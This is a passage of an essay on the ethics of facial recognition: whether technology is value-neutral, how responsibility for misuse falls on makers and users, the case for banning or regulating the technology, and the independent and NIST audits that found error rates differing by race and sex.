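That leaves premise 2, the value-neutrality thesis. The defence fails even if the thesis is true, but the thesis still matters because a maker whose design encourages a bad use has contributed more to that use than one whose design does not. The thesis is also popular with makers. According to an essay published by IEET, a think tank concerned with emerging technologies, it "seems to absolve them of responsibility" for the ill effects of what they create.

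### Can a tool carry values?

Most philosophers of technology reject the thesis that technology is value-neutral, and explicit defences are rare. Joseph Pitt defended it in a 2014 essay named after the slogan "Guns don't kill, people kill". In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Miller reconstructs Pitt's argument roughly as follows. An artefact can contain values in an interesting sense only if someone can identify them by examining it. Nobody can, so artefacts contain no values, or contain them only trivially.

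Pitt defines a value as an endorsement of some state of affairs that motivates people to act, and it is hard to see how a bridge could endorse anything. He challenges critics to find the value on a blueprint, where they will see numbers for the height of an overpass and the depth of the roadbed. He thinks they have no principled way of telling which number is a moral matter. People also disagree about what an object stands for. A university's football stadium may mean prestige to its president and a professional career to a player. Pitt grants that engineers weigh cost against safety when they choose a design, but he calls this sense of "value-laden" trivial because anyone who makes a decision weighs some values against others.

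He also has a moral reason for his view, that people blame machines to excuse themselves. "Machines don't make you do anything," he writes. This is a strong point about facial recognition, since a detective who arrests the wrong man should not be able to blame the software. But Miller replies that weapons companies also excuse themselves, by claiming that technology is neutral. Holding the developer responsible does not require excusing the detective, because blame is not a fixed amount to be divided between them.

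*Technology and Neutrality* interprets Pitt as claiming that no artefact could ever embody a moral value. A single counterexample would refute this claim, and critics usually offer the gas chambers of the Holocaust. Even if that example succeeds, facial recognition might still be neutral.

A less literal version of the thesis is harder to dismiss. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) describes Pitt as "virtually alone" in supposing that his opponents are looking for values physically inside objects. The more usual reading is that values become linked to a technology only when somebody uses it. To refute that, critics must show that the design itself makes certain kinds of effects likely. This is a fair demand and a better test of facial recognition than looking for values in a blueprint.

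Langdon Winner's example from 1980 is the most famous attempt to show that technology is not neutral. Winner argued that the New York planner Robert Moses deliberately built overpasses on the Long Island parkways too low for buses, which kept Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport away from the beaches. Historians have disputed the story. Pitt answers that even if it is true, bus companies could have bought lower buses, and the same bridges would then have kept nobody out. Miller replies that bridges are hard to replace and outlast the attitudes of the people who built them. He makes the same point about software, noting that in 2016 the US nuclear arsenal still depended on 1970s computers with eight-inch floppy disks.

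According to Miller, Winner also allowed that the value-laden feature might belong either to a whole type of technology or only to particular examples of it. This distinction is useful for facial recognition. Particular products have a higher false match rate for one racial group, which a better algorithm can reduce. But every identification system that works can be used to find out who a stranger is from a photograph, without asking them.

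Heyndels agrees with Miller that Pitt is wrong but thinks most of Miller's objections fail. Miller had argued, for instance, that values can be present without being identifiable, since a blind admirer of archery may value excellence in it without being able to recognise a good archer. Heyndels answers that Pitt requires only that somebody be able to identify them. Heyndels thinks Pitt's real mistake is to treat artefacts as mere physical objects. A hammer has a function, and there are good and bad hammers, which no description of its mass and shape can capture. Historians and sociologists routinely identify the functions of artefacts, including unintended ones. One of Heyndels's examples is a 2009 HP camera that tracked a white woman's face but not a Black man's. The camera contributed to an existing inequality even if its designers meant no harm.

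Functions can also change, as when people began using dynamite to kill. Klenk (2021), in *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, objects that theories based on designers' intentions cannot account for such changes. He proposes looking instead at affordances, the actions an object makes more likely in given circumstances. Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, also rejects the view that technology is neutral and focuses on the possibilities for action that artefacts create. The IEET essay applies the same idea to guns, which "make it much more likely that people will be killed in a particular way".

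The likelihood of harm is a better basis for judging a tool than how it makes its owner feel. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek has argued that a gun turns the person holding it into a potential gunman. Miller, who carried an M-16 for about three years of non-combat military service, says it felt more like "a heavy broomstick". He contrasts this with Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx and felt like a superhero. Whatever they felt, either man could have killed someone far more easily with his gun than with a broomstick.

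Face search is not neutral in what it makes easier. Someone who photographed a stranger on a train once had little hope of learning her name. With a face search engine he may find it in minutes, whatever his reasons. When Amazon compares Rekognition with a computer, it emphasises a different point, that its product has many purposes. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) lists this as one of three meanings of "neutral", alongside being neutral before anyone uses it and being merely an application of value-free science. Rekognition does have many purposes, but this does not mean that its design favours them equally.

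None of this shows that the technology is bad overall. The historian Melvin Kranzberg's first law is that "Technology is neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral." Eric Schatzberg, in his part of Schatzberg and Vinsel's *Kranzberg's First and Second Laws* (2018), says Kranzberg's explanation hardly makes the law "crystal clear", but Kranzberg's examples help. India kept using DDT after Western countries had banned it, because it had malaria to fight and could not afford the alternatives. Kranzberg cites World Health Organization figures showing that DDT cut malaria deaths there from 750,000 a year to 1,500. The right policy on DDT therefore depended on the place. Kranzberg also warned that many problems arise when people use an apparently benign technology "on a massive scale", and scale is the difference between an officer comparing two photographs and a network of cameras scanning millions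 of faces.

*On Good and Evil, the Mistaken Idea That Technology Is Ever Neutral* (2024) takes a more favourable view of the technology. It describes every technology as "double-charged", with pulls towards good and evil that are seldom equal, and compares digital technologies to a Swiss Army knife rather than a bayonet. Yet it also calls design "a moral act" and rejects attempts to shift all the responsibility from designers to users, so its favourable view of the technology does not excuse the maker.

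### Four questions about responsibility

If neutrality does not determine who is to blame, four more ordinary questions seem especially relevant: whether the maker could foresee the bad use, whether it chose the buyer, whether it could have limited the use, and whether the harm would have happened anyway. The table applies these questions to the tools that executives used as comparisons.

| | Broom | Steel | Gun | Face search |
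|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable? | Only as a rare event | In general, but seldom for a given batch | Yes | Yes, often in detail |
| Maker chose the buyer? | No | Often, but not the final user | Chose the dealers | Yes, or chose to accept anyone |
| Maker could limit the use? | No | Hardly, after delivery | Partly, through design | Yes, if it runs the searches itself |
| Harm would happen anyway? | Nearly always | Usually | With another maker's gun, often; without guns, less often | With a rival's service, perhaps; without any such service, much less often |

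**Foreseeability.** A broom maker can predict that someone will use a broom to hit someone, but that is too vague to act on. Face search companies know far more about the harm their products may do. PimEyes's owner had staff watching for likely stalkers, so he had clearly foreseen that misuse. Microsoft predicted which people a California agency would wrongly detain. A maker that has not considered such harms may still be to blame. Heyndels argues that ignorance is sometimes culpable, and that people who create new technologies for many users have "a huge responsibility" to assess the potential harm. Amazon's repeated statement that nobody had reported any misuse is therefore less relevant than it sounds, because a company can foresee harm before anyone reports it.

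Vogels's comparison of Amazon to a steel mill helps Amazon less than he supposed if the mill knows it is supplying an arms factory, because it has then chosen to help make guns. Usually, though, a mill cannot know where its steel will end up. Clearview chose to sell to police forces and ruled out certain countries, so it bears some responsibility for the forces it accepted. PimEyes accepts almost anyone who pays. It would be odd if this reduced its responsibility, because any company could then escape blame by asking its customers fewer questions.

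The comparisons fail most clearly on the maker's control over how the product is used. A broom's maker has no part in what happens to it after it leaves the factory. When a customer searches on PimEyes, the company receives the photograph, runs the comparison and delivers the results. It can refuse at any point, and it has blocked thousands of accounts. A developer that installs software on a police force's own computers has less control, but it still supplies the algorithm and usually advises on the threshold for a match.

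PimEyes can control searches without knowing their purpose, and its owner reasonably objected that verifying every customer's identity would mean collecting more personal data. But the company already has a rule that people may search only for themselves, and it could enforce this by accepting only selfies taken live during the search. Honest customers already upload pictures of their own faces, so this check would require little extra data. Determined stalkers might get round it, but casual ones probably would not, and the company would presumably lose a good deal of business.

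The claim that someone else would sell the product anyway confuses the effect of one company withdrawing with the effect of every company withdrawing. If one gun maker closes, its customers can buy from another, but if nobody could buy a gun, some would-be killers would use knives and kill fewer people. Similarly, one company's withdrawal from face search may achieve little, but a rule that binds every company could achieve much more, as Smith argued.

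Even for a single company, the excuse that rivals would step in is weaker than it looks. Suppose rivals would take over nine-tenths of its searches, good and bad alike. By withdrawing, the company would prevent only a tenth of the harm but also give up only a tenth of the good, so their taking over doesn't change whether the good outweighs the harm. A company that discounts the stalking because others would have enabled it must discount the rescue of children for the same reason. The excuse is better when the rivals would be worse, as Axios suggested when Kairos refused to sell to the police, but then the company has to show that it is more careful than they are.

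The argument that someone else would have supplied the technology has another problem as a defence against blame, even if the prediction is correct. If five companies sell the same harmful service, each can truthfully say that the other four would have supplied it. If this excused them, nobody would be responsible for something that all five did.

Face search therefore does worse than brooms on all four questions and worse than steel on most of them. The closest comparison is with guns, which PimEyes's owner made himself, but it understates his company's control, because PimEyes takes part in every search while a gun maker does not take part in each shot.

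### Two tools that fit the same slogan

Knowing that a tool can be used for good or bad is not enough to judge whether it does more good than harm. In a hypothetical example, people use two tools 1,000 times each, and every good use produces one unit of benefit. With tool A, 10 percent of uses are bad, and each does 2 units of harm. With tool B, only 1 percent are bad, but each does 200 units of harm. Tool A therefore produces 900 units of benefit and 200 of harm, while tool B produces 990 of benefit and 2,000 of harm.

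| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Good uses | 900 | 990 |
| Bad uses | 100 | 10 |
| Harm from each bad use | 2 | 200 |
| Total benefit | 900 | 990 |
| Total harm | 200 | 2,000 |
| Balance | +700 | −1,010 |

People can use both tools for good or bad. Tool B does more harm than good, even though its maker could truthfully say that 99 percent of its customers behave well and that tool A's customers misbehave ten times as often. In general, if a share *g* of uses are good and each is worth one unit, a tool does more good than harm only if the average harm from a bad use is below *g*/(1 − *g*), which is 9 for tool A and 99 for tool B.

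The calculation also helps with the choice between a ban and regulation. Suppose a safeguard for tool B prevents a tenth of the good uses, leaving 891 units of benefit. If it stops 80 percent of the bad uses, the harm falls to 400 and the balance is +491. If it stops only 40 percent, the harm is 1,200 and the balance is −309, which is worse than the zero balance of a fully effective ban. The safeguard has to stop just over 55 percent of the bad uses to break even. A ban that ended all the good uses but left two of the ten bad ones would have a balance of −400, which is worse than the weaker safeguard.

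Nobody has reliable figures of this kind for face search. Victims rarely know that someone has secretly searched for them, and it is unclear how many units of harm to assign to a week in jail. Adding up the units also ignores who is harmed and who benefits. PimEyes's usefulness to many customers does not make up for the harm to a woman whose stalker uses it to find her.

### Banning the technology or regulating its uses

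Some advocates of a ban argue that the harms are too large for the benefits to justify, while others think the technology is objectionable in itself. Miller explains that a tool's good uses count in its favour and have to be weighed if the problem is that people will probably misuse it, but may not count at all if the tool is evil by design, just as slavery's economic benefits don't count in its defence.

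In *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression*, Woodrow Hartzog, a professor of law and computer science, and the philosopher Evan Selinger rely mainly on the size of the danger. They call the technology "a menace disguised as a gift" and compare it to the Trojan horse. In Stanford CIS's *We Built an ‘Unbelievable’ (but Legal) Facial Recognition Machine*, Hartzog explains how faces differ from fingerprints: people cannot easily hide them, cameras can capture them from far away, and governments already hold databases linking faces to names, such as driving licence records. A more accurate algorithm would not answer this argument and would probably strengthen it.

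Supporters of the ban also expect limited uses to spread. Hartzog argues in *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity* that even benign uses accustom people to the technology, and that US law makes the slide into mass surveillance "nearly inevitable". People would lose their obscurity, the protection they get from being hard for strangers to identify. This is a reason to object even to convenient and apparently harmless uses, but it depends on the prediction that they will lead to mass surveillance. Courts in many countries authorise telephone taps, yet the police have not come to listen to every call. A supporter of the ban could answer that a tap targets one suspect's line, whereas a live facial recognition camera has to scan everyone who walks past to find one person.

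In *Facial Recognition is the Plutonium of AI*, Stark (2019) argues that the technology is harmful by its nature, "regardless of the intentions of its makers". Luke Stark worked at Microsoft Research at the time but wrote in a personal capacity. Stark sees the fundamental problem as attaching numbers to human faces at all. Racist administrators have long sorted people by measuring their bodies, and Stark argues that software which reduces faces to comparable patterns continues this practice. On this view, the software would remain "irredeemably discriminatory" even if it were perfectly accurate. Stark compares using it to confirm people's identities online, when other methods work as well, to heating homes with plutonium.

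This is the most ambitious argument for a ban and, in its strong form, the least convincing. Measuring faces can serve racism, as the authorities' use of the software against the Uyghurs shows. But a recognition algorithm only compares faces, and need not assign any of them to a race. Stark concedes that not every abstraction of this kind is racist, yet also claims that facial recognition would incline even a society without racism towards it. The essay offers no direct evidence for this causal claim. The comparison with plutonium also doesn't support a complete ban. Space probes use plutonium under strict controls, and Stark would consider similar exceptions for facial recognition, such as a device to help visually impaired people.

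Daniel Castro of ITIF, a technology policy think tank, took nearly the opposite view. He told the news site VentureBeat that police departments could use facial recognition to address their own systemic bias. "I think the tool is neutral in that way," he said, adding that it could make those problems worse but not necessarily. He is right that it would not necessarily make them worse, but this restates premise 1. A department that wants to reform might use the software well. The policy also has to work for departments that do not want to reform, and Castro's remark gives no reason to expect them to use it well.

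Gikay (2022), in *Facial recognition*, makes a more substantial case for regulation. Asress Gikay, a lecturer in AI and law at Brunel University London, opposes a ban because the technology can help to find terrorists, missing children and people at risk of harming themselves. He accepts that it makes mistakes, that these fall more heavily on some groups, and that a state might use it to suppress protests. For British police he proposes:

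- a law limiting live facial recognition to suspects in crimes with a maximum sentence of more than about three years, as the EU's draft law then did;
- authorisation by a court or similar independent body, rather than a senior police officer;
- auditable standards, including the immediate deletion of images of people whom the system wrongly identifies;
- a legal duty on developers to train their software on sufficiently diverse faces.

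The last proposal is incompatible with the dual-use defence because it makes the developer responsible for part of what happens when the police use its product. Gikay wants to keep the technology, but he does not accept that only its users are responsible.

His weakest argument is that worrying about live facial recognition is inconsistent with tolerating so much other surveillance, such as London's CCTV. Hartzog and Selinger can use the existing cameras as a reason to worry more. Because the cameras are already there, adding software that identifies people is cheap. The software turns footage of an anonymous crowd into a record of who was there, which people did not agree to by accepting the cameras.

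Gikay's better argument is that a ban would also prevent uses that a court could approve case by case. Court approval would address much of the worry about secret or indiscriminate police use, if the court is independent and the police obey it. It would not address the worry about PimEyes, because no court reviews a subscriber's search before the results arrive. The case for a ban is therefore stronger for face search engines open to the public than for police searches under independent control, and it is weakest for verification, such as unlocking a phone.

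## Independent audits of commercial products and the companies' replies

A developer bears more responsibility if its product works worse for some people than for others even when no customer misuses it. Outsiders could check this without the developer's permission because Microsoft, IBM and Amazon sold face software as an online service, and anyone could open an account, upload photographs and get results. In 2017 and 2018, researchers at MIT and lawyers at the ACLU tested the services this way and published the results, naming the companies. IBM and Microsoft improved their products within months, while Amazon criticized the tests.

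### Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini was a graduate student at MIT working on an interactive art installation when she noticed an apparent bias in a face-tracking program, according to the MIT Media Lab. Software failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask.

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who was then at Microsoft Research, began by examining the photo collections that researchers used as benchmarks for facial analysis software. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) reported that people with lighter skin made up 79.6 percent of one collection and 86.2 percent of another. A product could therefore do badly on dark-skinned women and still get a high overall score.

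For "Gender Shades", Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. These parliaments had a high share of women, and their websites offered the photographs under permissive licences. Buolamwini, Gebru and a third person labelled each face using the six skin types of the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer. A surgical dermatologist supplied the definitive labels. Buolamwini and Gebru counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, partly because a label judged from a photograph could be off by one step. They preferred skin type to race because people who identify as Black in the United States have many skin tones, and because racial categories differ between countries.

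In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through the gender classifiers of Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a product of the Chinese company Megvii. They included Face++ because earlier studies had found that Western and Asian recognition systems each tended to do better on their own populations. The table gives the share of each group that each product misclassified.

| Group | Faces | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
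|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 271 | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 318 | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 296 | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 385 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 1,270 | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

IBM's product misclassified about 94 of the 271 darker-skinned women and one of the 385 lighter-skinned men. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap of that size. Buolamwini (2019) told Congress in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* that the error rate reached 47 percent for women with some of the darkest skin types, close to the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

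Worse photographs from the African parliaments could also have explained the errors. Nearly all the darker-skinned women sat in those parliaments, so the full results cannot separate skin type from photo quality. "Gender Shades" therefore examined South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members had a wide range of skin types. The pattern held, and Microsoft's classifier misclassified 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned South African women and nobody else in that group. This is good evidence against the photo-quality explanation, although the South African group included only about 27 lighter-skinned women. "Gender Shades" did not conclude that skin colour itself caused the errors. It suggested that dark skin might go along with facial shapes, or ways of presenting oneself as a man or a woman, that were rare in the companies' training photographs.

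### The 2019 follow-up

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, about two months before publication. Ruchir Puri, chief scientist of IBM Research, replied "pretty much right away", according to *Face recognition researcher fights Amazon over biased AI* (O'Brien, 2019). All three companies had released new versions by August 2018, when Buolamwini and Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of Toronto, repeated the test. They added two products that the first audit had left out, from Amazon and Kairos. The next table shows the gap in error rates, in percentage points, between the groups each product handled worst and best.

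| Product | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 |

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) reported that Amazon's classifier misclassified 31.37 percent of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. Its overall error rate was 8.66 percent, which would have looked acceptable on its own. Buolamwini told O'Brien that she had not expected Amazon to be a year behind its competitors.

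Naming the first three companies may have made them improve. IBM and Microsoft referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates, and VentureBeat reported that Microsoft had expanded its training data to cover more skin tones, genders and ages. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so we don't know whether those two were improving more slowly than the named companies. The named companies may also have tuned their products to this kind of photograph. The auditors had not given them the portraits, but the paper explained how to assemble the same collection.

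The speed of the improvement matters more for the dual-use defence than its cause. No police force or other customer contributed to these errors, and two of the three developers nearly closed the gap in little over a year. They could have looked for the gap before selling the product.

IBM released a collection of a million face images to help make facial recognition software fairer, but it took them from the photo-sharing site Flickr, whose users had not agreed to this use of their faces. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) warned that well-intentioned audits "may harm the very populations these measures are meant to protect", especially when the data are as sensitive as faces.

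### The ACLU's test on Congress

The ACLU tested identification by building a gallery of 25,000 publicly available arrest photos in Amazon's Rekognition. It searched the gallery for every member of the House and Senate, using Amazon's default threshold of 80 percent. The software reported false matches for 28 of the 535 members. The test cost $12.33, according to Snow (2018), in *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*. BuzzFeed News reported that Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist at Berkeley, independently verified the results for the ACLU.

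Twenty-eight false matches in 535 searches is an FPIR of about 5 percent. With a gallery of 25,000, the formula given earlier implies a false match rate of only about one in 465,000 per comparison.

People of colour made up 20 percent of Congress but nearly 40 percent of the false matches, or about 11 of the 28. The software falsely matched roughly one in ten members of colour and one in 25 white members. If the false matches had fallen on members at random, a result this lopsided would have occurred between 1 and 2 percent of the time. The difference is therefore probably real, but 28 cases are too few to measure it well.

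The test does not show how much of that difference came from the algorithm. Black people are overrepresented in US arrest photos, and Snow does not give the racial make-up of the gallery. Strangers of the same race and sex tend to get higher similarity scores, so a Black congressman faces more potential lookalikes among arrest photos than a white one does, even if the algorithm works equally well for both. A police force searching its own arrest photos would have the same problem, and would be partly responsible for the disparity because it chose which photos to search.

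### Is gender classification the wrong test?

Matt Wood of AWS replied to the follow-up audit in January 2019. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, he wrote that facial analysis, which includes guessing gender, is "completely different" from facial recognition in its technology and training data. ITIF's *Note to Press* (2019) called the two "as different as apple trees and apple sauce" and criticised the New York Times for presenting a study of gender classifiers as evidence about facial recognition. It added that police do not use software to determine the sex of people they meet.

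Buolamwini answered that any system that analyses faces needs checking for harmful bias, and that police can use gender classification to narrow a search, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. In later testimony, she cited a related Intercept report that IBM had equipped the New York police with tools to search video for people by hair colour and skin tone. The MIT Media Lab pointed out that the products in the first audit could match faces as well as classify them. The researchers had chosen to test gender classification because a task with two possible answers is easy to score.

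Wood and ITIF were right that error rates in gender classification do not carry over to facial recognition, and some press coverage blurred the difference. Buolamwini and Gebru had also written that others would need to test whether the gaps persisted in identification and verification. But Amazon sold both functions in one product. After an independent test found a large failure in one of them, a cautious company would have published an equally detailed test of the other. The only result Wood gave was that photos from parliamentary websites produced no false matches against a million other faces at a threshold of 99 percent. He did not break it down by sex or skin type, or say how many true matches such a strict threshold would miss.

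The objection does not apply to the ACLU's test, which used facial recognition. US government tests of recognition algorithms in 2019 also found large differences in error rates between demographic groups, but those tests did not include Amazon's algorithm.

### Did the ACLU use the wrong threshold?

Amazon replied that the ACLU should have raised the threshold. A spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that 80 percent was acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals", but that the company guided police to use at least 95 percent. The next day Wood recommended 99 percent, in a post excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018). An earlier Amazon example of identifying "persons of interest" had used 85 percent, according to a timeline by POGO, a US group that monitors the government.

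The threshold made a difference. Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) reports that Wood reran the test at the stricter setting with a gallery 30 times larger and got no false matches. Comparitech, a consumer technology site, compared 1,959 American and British politicians with four sets of 25,000 arrest photos and found no false matches at 95 percent. At 90 percent or higher, the software misidentified 12 politicians. Six of them were not white, although non-white members made up only about a fifth of Congress and a tenth of the UK Parliament. Twelve people are a small sample, but the result suggests that a stricter threshold can greatly reduce false matches without spreading them more evenly between white and non-white people.

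Snow replied that the ACLU had used the setting Amazon supplied. He told BuzzFeed News that Amazon did not ask customers what they were using Rekognition for, and that its website was then recommending a confidence threshold of 80 percent for recognising human faces.

The Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon, at the time the only police force known to be using Rekognition, was not following Amazon's advice either. When Gizmodo asked whether it kept to the 99 percent threshold, a spokesperson replied, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." The office had either left the default in place or was looking at the top candidates whatever their scores, so the ACLU's test was at least as strict as the real use. The office later explained that it treated results only as leads and that officers made the decisions. Amazon did not reprimand the office and called its work a good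 example of how the technology could help law enforcement.

Chris Adzima, an analyst at the sheriff's office, told O'Brien that because a human makes the final decision, the computer's bias "is not transferred over into any results or any action taken". This would be true only if the human reliably rejected the computer's wrong matches, which neither the ACLU nor the MIT researchers tested.

The dispute over the threshold shows how developers and deployers share responsibility. The sheriff's office could have chosen a stricter setting. But Amazon chose the default, changed its advice within a day of bad publicity, and ran every search on its own servers. It could presumably have required a minimum of 99 percent for police accounts instead of recommending one.

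### Was the version out of date?

Raji and Buolamwini tested Rekognition in August 2018 and published their results in January 2019. In between, Amazon released what Wood called "a significant set of improvements". He reported that AWS had tested the new version on more than 12,000 photographs of 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. ITIF noted that Kairos had also updated its product in October.

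Buolamwini replied that customers sometimes keep using old versions, and asked how many had moved to the new one. She also objected that Amazon had said too little about its test photographs for anyone to assess the result. Ethnicity is a poor substitute for skin type because a group labelled "Hispanic" or "South Asian" may include people with very light and very dark skin. Wood gave no error rates for any group and no separate results for the women in each group.

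Amazon's November 2018 update to Rekognition may well have fixed much of the problem, as Microsoft's update to its own product had. Any audit may describe a version that the developer has since replaced. But Amazon's argument that the audit tested an old version defends Rekognition only from November 2018 onward. Police in Oregon and Orlando had been using it since 2017, and if the new version was much better, the old one was presumably much worse than it needed to be.

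### Did the audits ignore confidence scores?

Many classifiers return a confidence score with each answer, such as "male, 90 percent". In its documentation, Amazon recommended acting only on scores of 99 percent or more where a mistake about gender could hurt someone. ITIF complained that Raji and Buolamwini had counted every answer equally, however low its confidence score. It cited IBM, which had repeated the audit on its own product and counted only answers with a confidence above 99 percent. IBM got an error rate of 3.46 percent for darker-skinned women, instead of 16.97 percent. ITIF wrongly attributed the higher figure to the first study, when it comes from the 2018 retest.

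This objection has some merit, since a customer who discards doubtful answers will make fewer mistakes. But it was not a fair criticism of the first audit, because in 2017 Microsoft and Face++ returned only a label, with no confidence score. Buolamwini added that a wrong answer may still get a high score, and that many users never change the default settings.

Discarding low-confidence answers can also hide a disparity. In the first audit, IBM's confidence scores were close to the maximum for lighter-skinned people and often lower for darker-skinned women, so a strict cut-off would discard more of the results for darker-skinned women. Suppose a product gives a confident answer for only 60 of 100 darker-skinned women and gets 58 of those right. Its error rate on those answers is about 3 percent, but 42 of the 100 women did not get a confident, correct answer. To judge IBM's figure, we would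 need to know how many faces in each group the company left out.

### The researchers' letter

On 3 April 2019, 26 AI researchers published a letter defending the audit and calling on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to the police. They included Yoshua Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize; Gebru; former Amazon scientist Anima Anandkumar; and employees of Google, Microsoft and Facebook. The signatories were replying to Wood and Michael Punke, Amazon's head of public policy.

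The signatories argued that facial analysis and recognition are related, because many researchers regard recognition as one kind of analysis and developers can use recognition data to train analysis software. Bias in one was therefore "cause for concern in the other", particularly in policing, as VentureBeat quotes them. They thought it didn't matter that the auditors had not followed Amazon's instructions, because a test should reflect how people use a product, and the sheriff's office was not following them either. They also denied that critics had withheld their data. The portraits were available under licence, and companies that could not accept the licence had obtained comparable results by following the paper's method, according to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*.

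The letter persuasively defends the audit as a warning. Bias in a gender classifier is a good reason to test the recognition software sold with it, though it does not prove that the recognition software is biased. The demand to stop sales to police rests more on the letter's other claims, that no law or standard ensured police would respect civil liberties and that officers may trust a computer's answer too much (automation bias). Those would be reasons for concern even if Rekognition had performed equally well on everyone.

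### From a test score to a police search

These audits established that several large companies were selling products that worked much worse for some groups than for others, and that the companies either had not noticed or had not told their customers. However, the audits are poor evidence of how often police searches go wrong. They mostly used clear official portraits, whereas police often have a blurred CCTV still, which would probably make the errors worse. The ACLU also searched for people who were presumably not in the gallery, so nearly any match had to be false. In police searches, the culprit is sometimes in the gallery. Estimating wrongful arrests would also require the number of searches, the settings in use and the share of false leads that officers reject.

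In 2019, nobody outside the police could have made that estimate. Buolamwini told Congress that US police departments, unlike those in the UK, did not report how their systems performed in practice, and that no law required them to. Wood nonetheless repeated in his January post that Amazon had received no reports of misuse by police.

The audits' scores are out of date, because companies have replaced the versions tested and IBM has left the market. Later audits have covered other populations and functions. Parsheera and Jain (2023) tested how well four commercial products detected and analysed faces in an Indian context, because companies were making claims about accuracy without checking what accuracy meant there. The dispute over terms has also continued. When Lauren Rhue audited software that guesses people's emotions, Biometric Update complained that a journalist had once again called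 it facial recognition.

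## Government laboratory tests of error rates by race, sex and age

Government laboratories can test facial recognition on a much larger scale than outside auditors. They also test recognition itself, so their tests are not open to the objection that the MIT audits measured gender classification. For its 2019 study of how error rates differ between demographic groups, NIST ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people.

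NIST runs the algorithms on government photographs that it does not release. It holds the threshold fixed and counts both false positives and misses for each group. Grother and colleagues criticize most academic studies for comparing misses at a fixed false positive rate, which hides the differences in false positives that can arise when a real system applies one threshold to everybody.

The main drawback of these tests is that developers choose which algorithms to submit. The 2019 study tested prototypes that were not necessarily on sale, so a company that did well may sell its customers different software.

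### What NIST found in 2019

NIST used four collections of photographs: US mugshots, portraits of applicants for immigration benefits, visa photographs, and pictures of travellers entering the United States. Only the mugshots had race labels. For the others, NIST used country of birth as a rough substitute for race and included only 24 countries that have had little long-distance immigration.

False positives varied far more than misses. The differences of tenfold to more than a hundredfold mentioned earlier were in false positives, while misses usually varied less than threefold. In one-to-one comparisons, Grother and colleagues found these patterns in false positives:

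- **Race and origin.** Rates were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. In the US mugshots, they were highest for American Indians.
- **Sex.** Women had two to five times as many false positives as men with most algorithms.
- **Age.** Rates were higher for children and the elderly than for middle-aged adults.

Several algorithms from Chinese developers were an exception, with low false positive rates for East Asian faces.

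Misses followed a less consistent pattern. In the mugshots, Black people had the lowest miss rates, though Grother and colleagues warn that this might reflect the time between photographs. In the border pictures, which were of lower quality, people born in Africa and the Caribbean had higher miss rates than others.

With the mugshots, the software was more likely to confuse two Black people with each other but less likely to miss a true match, so it is too simple to say that it "works worse" on Black people. We would expect this pattern if Black people's similarity scores tended to be higher both for photos of the same person and for photos of different people, because more of their comparisons would then pass a fixed threshold. A police force that checked only how often its software found the right person would not notice the extra false matches.

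NIST tested identification separately on 1.6 million FBI mugshots. It set each algorithm's threshold using the false positive rate for white men, then applied that threshold to everyone else.

 

According to NIST's annex of identification results, the three settings gave white men false positives in 3, 30 or 300 of every 1,000 searches. Black women had higher rates than other groups, but not with every algorithm. NIST (2019) noted in its press release that the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate.

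NIST had been giving developers demographic results for one-to-one algorithms since 2017, hoping they would fix the differences. Grother and colleagues concede that developers who enter NIST's tests mainly want to reduce misses overall, so they had less reason to equalise false positives.

### NIST's results since 2019

The 2019 figures describe algorithms that are now at least seven years old. NIST has continued testing, and developers had submitted more than 350 algorithms to its one-to-one test by March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. To measure false positives, NIST's *FRTE Demographics* compares good portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, which is a harder test than comparing random strangers.

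The differences remain large for many algorithms. In 2022, NIST introduced a measure that divides the false match rate of the worst-affected group by the geometric mean for all groups (an average suited to comparing ratios). A result of 1 would mean equal rates. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reported results ranging from slightly over 6 to over 300.

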